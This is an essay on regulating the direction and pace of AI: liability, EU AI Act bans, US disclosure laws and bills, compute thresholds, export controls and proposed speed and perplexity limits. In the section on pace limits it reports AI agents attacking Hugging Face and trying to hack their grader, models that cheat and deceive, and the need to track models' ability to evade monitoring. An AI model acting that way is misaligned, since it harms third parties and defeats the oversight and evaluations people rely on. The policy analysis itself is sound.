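Clancy's *How to Impede Technological Progress* reviews studies of policies that made some research more expensive or less profitable. Several of these policies changed what researchers did. For example, when a medical field had more competition from generic drugs, companies did less early research in it and moved some of their effort to biological drugs, which are harder to copy.

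Liability can also reduce useful research. Around 1990, after two makers of medical implants went bankrupt, injured patients sued the companies that had supplied the raw materials. Many suppliers then stopped selling to any implant maker. Patents for implants grew more slowly than those for other medical devices, by about 0.3 to 0.5 a year in each technology class. Implant patents recovered after Congress exempted most suppliers in 1998. Similarly, if courts held data centres responsible for every AI model they hosted, the owners might refuse small developers whose work they couldn't afford to check.

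Protection from liability can have the opposite effect. In 1986, the United States created a fund to compensate people harmed by certain vaccines and shielded the manufacturers from lawsuits. Clancy cites research finding that this and similar policies led to more late-stage trials.

Safety rules can change the direction of research without slowing it down. After a fatal accident at a chemistry laboratory in Los Angeles, the University of California tightened its safety rules. The laboratories that worked most with dangerous substances published about 1.2 fewer papers a year that mentioned them, out of an average of 7.7 for all laboratories, but showed no clear fall in their total output. Safety rules for AI might similarly move researchers to other projects without reducing their output.

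The leading organisations usually respond least when incentives change. Implant makers with the most patents cut back less than others, perhaps because they could negotiate better contracts or find foreign suppliers. In fields with more generic competition, the typical drug company sharply reduced its early research, but Clancy reports no detectable reduction among companies that had recently launched the most drugs in those fields. During the Second World War, the US government kept about one in 25 patent applications secret, which stopped inventors from selling their inventions to the public. Afterwards, small companies moved away from the affected fields, but large ones did not.

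This is discouraging for AI, because a few rich developers build the most capable models. An ordinary tax or insurance requirement might drive out their smaller competitors while barely changing the leaders' plans. Liability for a catastrophe could instead influence the leaders more, since a rich company has more to lose. Clancy also suggests that policies strong enough to work may not last, because they impose large costs on a few companies that can organise against them. Implant makers, for instance, lobbied for the exemption their suppliers received.

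### Someone has to measure the harm

Liability and taxes on harm let companies look for the cheapest way to avoid damage, such as a safer design or a different product. Officials don't need to predict which method will succeed, but a court, insurer or legislature still has to estimate the damage.

After a security breach at a clinic, investigators can measure the harm by adding up the cost of repairing the system and helping the patients. It is much harder to measure the harm to a graduate whom no company hires because an AI agent does the junior work. She may never know that AI was the reason, and a court would be unlikely to treat a vacancy that never opened as an injury. A tax could take account of her loss without identifying her, but the government would have to estimate such losses across the whole economy. In Acemoglu's study of automation, counting pay cuts for only half the workforce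 halved the correction he recommended.

A rough estimate of harm is sometimes enough to set a charge, but people disagree about whether some products cause any harm at all. Before taxing companion chatbots, a legislature would have to decide whether an evening spent talking to one leaves a lonely person worse off.

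## Laws that ban, license or screen capabilities

A legislature can also ban a product outright instead of putting a price on its harm. Few AI laws do this. Most require developers to disclose information, such as their safety plans or a serious accident, but still let them sell the product. Some proposed laws would require a specific precaution. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Almost any product with a working off switch could comply.

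A few laws and bills determine whether companies may build, sell or use certain AI systems at all. A September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The European Union's existing bans instead apply to certain purposes, regardless of how capable the system is.

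### The uses that Europe forbids

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's bans have applied since February 2025. The table lists the main bans, with an example of each.

| Forbidden practice | Example | Exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring people on their social behaviour | A welfare office cuts a family's benefits over something unrelated | Scoring for a related and lawful purpose, such as a credit check |
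| Inferring emotions at work or school | An employer monitors staff for signs of anger | Medical and safety uses |
| Predicting crime from someone's profile alone | Police flag a man because of his personality and nationality | Support for a human judgement based on facts about a crime |
| Manipulating people or exploiting their weaknesses | A chatbot uses hidden techniques to push users into ruinous purchases | Covers only significant harm, actual or likely |
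| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Officers scan every face in a square | Abduction victims, imminent attacks, suspects in serious crimes |

The Act also bans indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring people's race, politics or sexual orientation from their bodies or faces.

These bans are the clearest legal answer to the admissibility question, because an employer can't justify an emotion detector by proving that it is accurate and secure. European legislators decided that employers should not have this power over their staff, a judgement that none of the frontier safety frameworks makes.

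The bans mostly cover sale and use, though, and leave research alone. Under the European Commission's guidelines, for example, a call centre may not use AI to track its employees' anger but may track its customers'. The company that makes the detector loses some buyers but keeps others, so it still has a reason to improve the product. A general-purpose model may also learn to detect anger in a voice without being trained for that, and the Act doesn't require its developer to remove the ability. The Act exempts military and national security uses, so it would not have settled Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon if the dispute had happened in Europe.

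The significant-harm condition leaves another gap. Companion apps that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye are manipulative in the ordinary sense, but a regulator would have to show that the manipulation caused significant harm or was likely to.

Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to extend the Act's bans to AI systems that make such images without consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. They also agreed to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027.

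Enforcement started slowly. National authorities enforce most of the bans, and many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them. Rules can also be hard to enforce against foreign companies. Clearview AI, an American firm, built a search engine for faces from photographs on the internet. When the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024 under older privacy law, Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. Enforcing the bans against governments may be no easier. In 2025 Hungary changed its law so that the police could use facial recognition on people who attended banned Pride events. Critics said this would break the AI Act.

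A company with more to lose in Europe has to take the bans seriously, because the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Based on its annualized third-quarter revenue, Anthropic could be fined up to $4.8 billion.

The Act treats general-purpose models differently. Their developers must document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

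Its legal grounds for doing so are broad, because the Act defines systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. But the code of practice that most large developers follow concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. A developer can meet all these duties without explaining why it built a capability.

### Disclosure laws and an informal licence

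American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law protects employees who report dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

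New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature first passed a version that would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Negotiations with the governor removed that clause, the only one that could have stopped a release. IAPP's *A view from DC* puts the maximum penalties under the state laws at $1 million to $3 million. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so these laws probably depend more on embarrassing developers than on fining them.

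CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around publishing and implementing safety frameworks. A law that requires companies to publish their frameworks mostly lets them choose which dangers to list.

The federal government relies on cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in early June 2026, asks developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also orders the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other bodies to set up a clearinghouse where developers and critical infrastructure operators can coordinate finding and fixing security flaws. Taking part in the clearinghouse is also voluntary, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

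The review soon looked less voluntary. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but launched a limited preview at the government's request. The administration cleared a general release in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers this a licensing system in practice. It is an unusual one, because no law says when officials may refuse a release, and a developer has nothing to appeal against.

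Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting, calls the result "ad hoc governance". It also notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models, has a $15 million budget. Anthropic spent that much on research computing about every seven hours in the first half of 2026.

### Three bills before Congress

Companies have proposed federal rules of their own. OpenAI published a blueprint in June, but *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) finds that the government evaluation described in the blueprint could not block a release. In October, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would arguably make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign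 groups had asked the Senate in September for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals before Congress by December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a federal draft in June would have restricted state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

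| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who examines the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| How the government could stop a release | An emergency order | By refusing the approval that every advanced model needs | By blocking a model before release, or with an emergency order |
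| Grounds | Imminent catastrophic risk | Danger | Unacceptable danger |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, estimates that roughly five companies would meet these thresholds. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify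 the order.

The bill defines a catastrophe by almost the same toll as California's law. The incident must involve weapons, serious crimes that the model commits without human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The July version would make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe, which would give developers more protection than the current informal system does.

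The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs says the Secretary's emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That power would take effect almost at once, but most of the bill would take 18 months to come into effect. CAISI could also require companies to keep meaningful human oversight of their AI research and to limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would rule out a whole use of AI, though still for safety reasons.

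None of the bills would let the government stop a release because a capability serves a bad purpose or puts too many people out of work. If OpenAI revived its adult mode, all three would allow it unless the underlying model were dangerous for another reason.

The earlier *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, started from broader concerns, including risks to civil liberties and "healthy labor and other markets". It would keep advanced systems out of interstate commerce until they met federal criteria. But Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes tests of the training data and the model itself, including searches for vulnerabilities. Those tests could find that a model leaks secrets, but they would provide little evidence of how many clerks it will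 replace. A legislature that wants to screen for job losses needs different evidence and has to decide how many losses to accept.

### Counting chips

All these laws have to specify which developers they cover, and most do so by measuring computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. A government can stop a shipment of chips, but it can't recall data or code that people have copied. Officials can also count chips and the operations they perform. Finally, the supply chain passes through a few firms, such as ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA, so a government needs only their cooperation.

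A common rule of thumb for the amount of training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A compute threshold identifies large models but not what they are for. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold in SB 53, whether the text comes from medical journals or from recordings of sales calls.

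A compute threshold can also miss important models. The base model for DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one, yet the model came close to the best American systems on many tests. Sastry and colleagues warn that small, specialised models with dangerous abilities could also escape such thresholds. They also worry about privacy and about how much power these controls would give to whoever ran them.

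Export controls are the fullest test so far of restricting AI capabilities by law. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though the Trump administration later allowed more sales. Lawfare reports that a 2026 rule caps shipments of each chip at half its American sales. China could still buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 of NVIDIA's H200 chips, about twice what its own factories were expected to make that year. According to Lawfare, that is enough to train models that match or surpass the best American ones.

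The rule also requires precautions to keep the chips away from the Chinese military. Critics think this attempt to control the chips' use as well as their number is the weakest part of the rule. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security found that the certifications face "significant verification challenges", because someone can redirect the chips once they are inside China. Customs officers can check how many chips are shipped, but they can't tell whether the chips will train a coding agent or a system for choosing military targets.

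If the smuggling allegations are correct, counting exported chips has failed too. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* describes a congressional inquiry into claims that the Chinese military obtained chips exported to a Chinese company. It also describes a House bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, that would have Congress review export licences. Senators introduced their version, the *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026), in April. In December, members of both parties questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that allegedly reached China through the company Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion.

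Governments can tailor compute rules to the kind of capability being developed, but only if they have more information. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in 2025, set a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, than for other models. To apply the lower threshold, officials had to know what the training data contained, which they could not learn by counting chips.

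Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could also steer AI by giving beneficial projects more computing power. SB 53 takes a small step in this direction by setting up a group to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute. Like any other subsidy, public computing power helps the chosen projects but doesn't stop a rich developer from training whatever it likes on its own machines.

### When permission is worth the wait

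Prior approval delays good products as well as bad ones. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) uses a mathematical model to compare prior approval with ordering a product off the market later and with making the company pay for harm. In the model, nobody knows at first whether the product is good or bad for society. Testing is costly and produces evidence slowly, and evidence may accumulate at a different rate once people are using the product.

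An ideal planner tracks the probability q that the product is good. The planner gives up testing if q falls to a lower limit, launches if q reaches an upper limit, and withdraws the product later if bad news lowers q far enough. An unregulated company in the model earns the same whether the product is good or bad, so it launches immediately and never withdraws.

A simplified example shows why the power to withdraw a capability matters. Suppose a capability has a useful life of five years and an 80% chance of being good. Society gains 10 units a year if it is good and loses 30 units a year if it is bad. One year of either testing or public use will show whether it is good or bad.

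If the capability is an online service that regulators can shut down, launching it at once is worth 34 on average (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 30). Testing it first is worth 32, because society loses a year of benefits, so requiring prior approval does slightly more harm than good. If the developer releases it as an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it, and the harm could last all five years. Launching at once is then worth only 10 (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 150), while testing first is still worth 32. Prior approval therefore makes most sense for releases that nobody can undo.

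Liability could make the company weigh these risks itself, but Henry and colleagues find that it works badly when most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose the company receives only 4 of the 10 that society gains each year but pays for all the harm. With the same 80% chance of success, society gains an expected 2 from a year on the market (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30), but the company loses an expected 2.8 (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 30), so it stays out.

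They therefore recommend lenient approval and protection from lawsuits for products with large benefits to outsiders. When those benefits are small, they recommend using liability as well, to discourage too much experimentation. This roughly matches existing practice. New drugs go through long clinical trials but rarely lead to lawsuits, while makers of ordinary consumer goods need little approval and worry more about being sued.

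Aircraft fall in between, with fairly lenient certification and serious liability. Henry and colleagues note that the tests for Boeing's 737 MAX took less than two years, while developing and approving a drug takes twelve years on average. Two of the aircraft then crashed, killing 346 people, so the threat of liability had not been enough to make up for weak certification.

This reasoning would favour supportive approval for an AI system that finds new antibiotics, since patients everywhere would gain more than the developer earned. A companion chatbot gives most of its benefit to its paying users, so there is less reason to shield its maker from lawsuits. But the model assumes that a company can pay for the damage it is liable for. A start-up that could cause $50 billion of damage couldn't pay for it, which strengthens the case for requiring approval beforehand.

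The approval model also assumes that enough evidence will eventually show whether a product is good. That is reasonable for a drug's side effects but not for a dispute about values, such as the one over erotic chat. In such a dispute, approval can only make somebody responsible for the decision.

### Whether to regulate before the danger is clear

The writer Adam Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws and otherwise leaves AI to develop under voluntary standards. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the best historical argument for this view. Strict regulation arguably made nuclear power too expensive, and air pollution from the fuels burned instead has probably cut short hundreds of thousands of lives. People blame a licensing office for an accident it allowed, but seldom for a medicine or power station it prevented.

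Winter and Bullock accept much of this but reply that almost nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important to armies as nuclear fission did, governments will regulate it, and an unprepared government will probably do it badly. They recommend avoiding heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on expert staff, information and flexible legal powers. They think this spending could be worthwhile even if 95% of it achieved nothing.

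They oppose licensing modeled on drug approval because governments predict technology poorly and struggle to change their own rules. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the overall danger if research continued in authoritarian states.

This is a sensible plan for a danger that arrives gradually and that officials can reverse. FRONTIER's emergency orders fit it well, since they would place little burden on a developer until something went wrong. But a government loses some options while it prepares. It can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, and Acemoglu's work suggests that redirecting research can become more expensive each year. Building expertise also doesn't settle which purposes officials should forbid.

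Winter and Bullock also argued in April 2026 that their approach was more politically realistic than stricter rules. By December, Schiff had introduced a licensing bill in the Senate, according to Targeted News Service, but Congress had not passed it.

Europe's experience suggests that the difficulty of predicting how AI will develop is a better argument against some rules than others. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later had to add a set of duties for general-purpose models. The original ban on social scoring needed much less rewriting because it prohibits a way of treating people, regardless of how the software works. Even so, the list of banned uses did not include apps that undress people in photographs, and legislators agreed to add them only after the images had spread.

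## Limits on the pace of development, and who escapes them

In autumn 2026, leaders of the biggest AI companies began asking for common limits on how fast they could develop AI. In September, Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of models. The second was that in July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

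He had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, so nobody would have known how to use the extra time. Today's models do cheat and deceive, and he believes another year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. A company that paused alone would mostly give up its lead, as the race models predict, so he wanted limits that applied to everyone.

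### Three steps and five principles

In Amodei's first step, each company would admit embedded evaluators, who could check whether it kept its promises. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

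In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Three of them (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators) would produce evidence about a developer's models. The fourth is a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the fifth would slow frontier development generally. The speed limit, the most concrete of the five, would require a company to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days.

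A wait of this kind would change the direction of AI development as well as its speed, because it makes a model less valuable to its developer but not to customers. If a developer replaces its best model every six months, a 75-day wait removes about 40% of the time in which that model could work on AI research. Anthropic's 14-day wait removes about 8%. The developer could sell the model during the wait, so some effort might move from automating research to products. These percentages overstate the effect, since the developer could keep using the previous model for research.

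### A limit on how well a model predicts

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on capability itself. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, they argue that the wish to keep people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how far it surpasses them. Their two principles, quoted in a commentary of the same title by Downes (2026), are that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

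Downes calls this proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The complaint is fair, since the proposal gives no number. But eight days earlier OpenAI had suggested a way to measure a limit, when its chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity.

Perplexity is another way of stating pretraining loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

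Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The log-perplexity is 0.80. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.2, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, for a log-perplexity of 0.50 and a perplexity of about 1.6.

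The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central paragraph of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to not crossing a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example of a suitable milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

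At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for OpenAI's models since February 2026, a developer would pass through the window Pachocki describes in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate. A limit would therefore have to be in place well before any developer reached that window.

A limit tied to a milestone could improve the direction of research. A better way of monitoring models may earn a developer little, because few customers can see it. If the developer needed it to train a more profitable model, monitoring research would be worth a great deal. This incentive is probably the proposal's main strength, but it depends on a milestone that is hard to fake. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

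### Where the effort would go

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December. He praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and released Anthropic's own, but saw three problems with using such figures as a limit. The first is that perplexity does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, gives the scores behind this objection.

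| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (log-perplexity) | General capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point for comparison | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | Almost the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o, so its gains for 18 months came from training after pretraining. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), even GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until the end of 2025.

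Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure at almost no expense. They could change how they train a model so that its loss looked worse but the finished product was just as good. For example, if loss were measured on code, as OpenAI has done with its own, a developer near the limit could leave some code out of pretraining and teach the model programming afterwards.

The measure can also mislead when no one is gaming it. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If another model gave the passage in the example above the same probability as the first model, 0.04, but split it into six tokens, its log-perplexity would be 0.54 instead of 0.80. It would look much closer to the limit without predicting any better. Dividing by words or characters would fix this, and OpenAI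 staff quickly replied that the adjustment was easy and that they had not made a specific proposal. Deliberate gaming is harder to fix, although Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game than this one.

The third objection matters most for the direction of AI development. If a rule limits only pretraining, developers will put more money and computing power into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could make models more likely to depart from their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

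A cap on pretraining would also favour particular abilities. Because reinforcement learning works best where a program can grade the results, the cap would push developers further towards work that is easy to check and that businesses already buy, and away from the broad learning that improves many subjects together. This shift would be an unintended result of which part of training the rule measured.

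It is unclear how far developers could go in this direction. If Pachocki is right that later methods mostly harness what pretraining has produced, the gains from reinforcement learning should eventually shrink, and the cap would slow developers after all. OpenAI kept making progress on one base model for 18 months, which suggests that this could take a long time.

Adding measures would close some of the gaps. Besides loss, Kaplan wants to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The last would be especially useful to outsiders, who could see effort moving from one kind of work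 to another, whether or not a rule had caused it.

Stein-Perlman prefers to cap computing power, but it is hard to decide where to set the cap. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many with far fewer. A cap on each model at that level, which is the threshold in California's law, would not have restricted most of them. A cap on a company's total computing would be harder to avoid, but it would also restrict safety research and service to customers unless the rule exempted them.

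Under any limit on finished models, researchers can keep discovering better training methods while they wait, another weakness that Lorica draws from Kaplan's post. When the limit rises, the developer can use a year of discoveries at once. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) anticipated part of this problem, arguing that regulation would become more diffuse once capability stopped coming mainly from larger pretraining runs. It recommended more transparency and a search for new technical bottlenecks that regulators could watch.

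### Slower adoption, sector by sector

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask a related question: how fast should people adopt a powerful technology? In their model, an economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that is more productive and improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will cause a disaster, but people become more confident that it is safe as time passes without one. If disaster strikes, some sectors can return to the old technology, but others may be stuck with the new one.

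The reason to go slowly is that adopters may be unable to reverse course. Suppose a new technology would bring a first-year benefit of 10 each to online advertisers and electricity grid operators, with a 10% chance that a serious flaw comes to light that year. Advertisers could drop the technology and would lose 20. Grid operators would have rebuilt their controls around it, so they could not go back and would lose 300. The expected loss is 2 for advertisers and 30 for grid operators, against a benefit of 10 for each, so advertisers should adopt at once and grid operators should wait for better evidence.

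Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is best to adopt a new technology in a few sectors first, and typically to speed up as evidence accumulates. They also find that if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt more slowly, because a sector that cannot reverse adoption would face a harm that grew every year.

Private firms in the model adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Taxing every sector at the same rate helps but generally can't produce the best adoption path. In the example, if firms ignore the harm entirely, a tax below 10 lets both sectors adopt and a tax above 10 stops both. Only a rule that treats the sectors differently lets advertisers adopt the technology while keeping it out of the grid.

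The model supports limits on where people use AI more directly than it supports limits on what developers build. A cap on perplexity resembles the uniform tax, since it would hold back both an advertising tool and a grid controller. But sector rules can't replace limits on a capability such as finding security flaws, because someone who wants to attack the grid doesn't need its operators to adopt AI.

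The value of waiting also depends a good deal on how people learn about the danger. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main model, evidence arrives over time, no matter how many sectors use the technology. In Gans's model of harmful technologies, people find out by using them. If Gans is closer to the truth, people learn less by waiting, and a cautious government would want small trials in sectors that can later stop using the technology.

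### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Agreements between competitors to slow AI development may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly hurts customers, just as an agreement to raise prices does. Amodei acknowledged the problem in September and wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law.

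Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that within a week, on 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California. They want an injunction and three times their damages. They allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and their complaint contains no leaked emails. The alleged offer is Amodei's essay. Two days after it, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and a day later OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

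Public statements in favour of a slowdown don't prove that anyone agreed to one, and the plaintiffs would have to show that customers suffered. But tripled damages could be very large, so a company's lawyers may advise it to say less to its rivals about safety.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts whether safety agreements between AI companies need special protection, and they mostly opposed an exemption. The most common answer was that existing law is enough to distinguish a narrow safety agreement from a cartel, but that guidance would help. The Justice Department can issue a letter saying whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement, and the Federal Trade Commission can give an advisory opinion. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber represents businesses and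 gives no count of the answers, so the report shows a range of expert views rather than survey results.

Another contributor was less confident about existing law and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. An AI company that defended a slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument.

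Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and suggest ways to organise safety talks until Washington acts. Companies already have some lawful options. Each can adopt a limit on its own, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that laboratories could follow individually. They can also ask Congress for a law, since American courts protect lobbying even when it would reduce competition. A legal limit would largely solve the antitrust problem because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

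### Models from outside the agreement

Even a lawful limit would bind only some developers. Economists call it leakage when an activity moves to firms or countries that a rule does not reach. A customer who finds American models too expensive or too slow to improve can download a Chinese one.

American companies already build products on Chinese open models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Downloads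 are a rough guide to use, because a company may download a model and never use it, or run a single copy for millions of people.

Cursor's case shows how leakage could combine with a badly chosen measure. The company took a Chinese base model and did most of its own work in later training. If an American law capped pretraining loss but covered only models that a firm had pretrained itself, a firm could avoid the cap by starting from someone else's base model. Lawmakers could instead regulate the finished product wherever its parts came from, which would cover Cursor but not a user running the Chinese model on a private computer.

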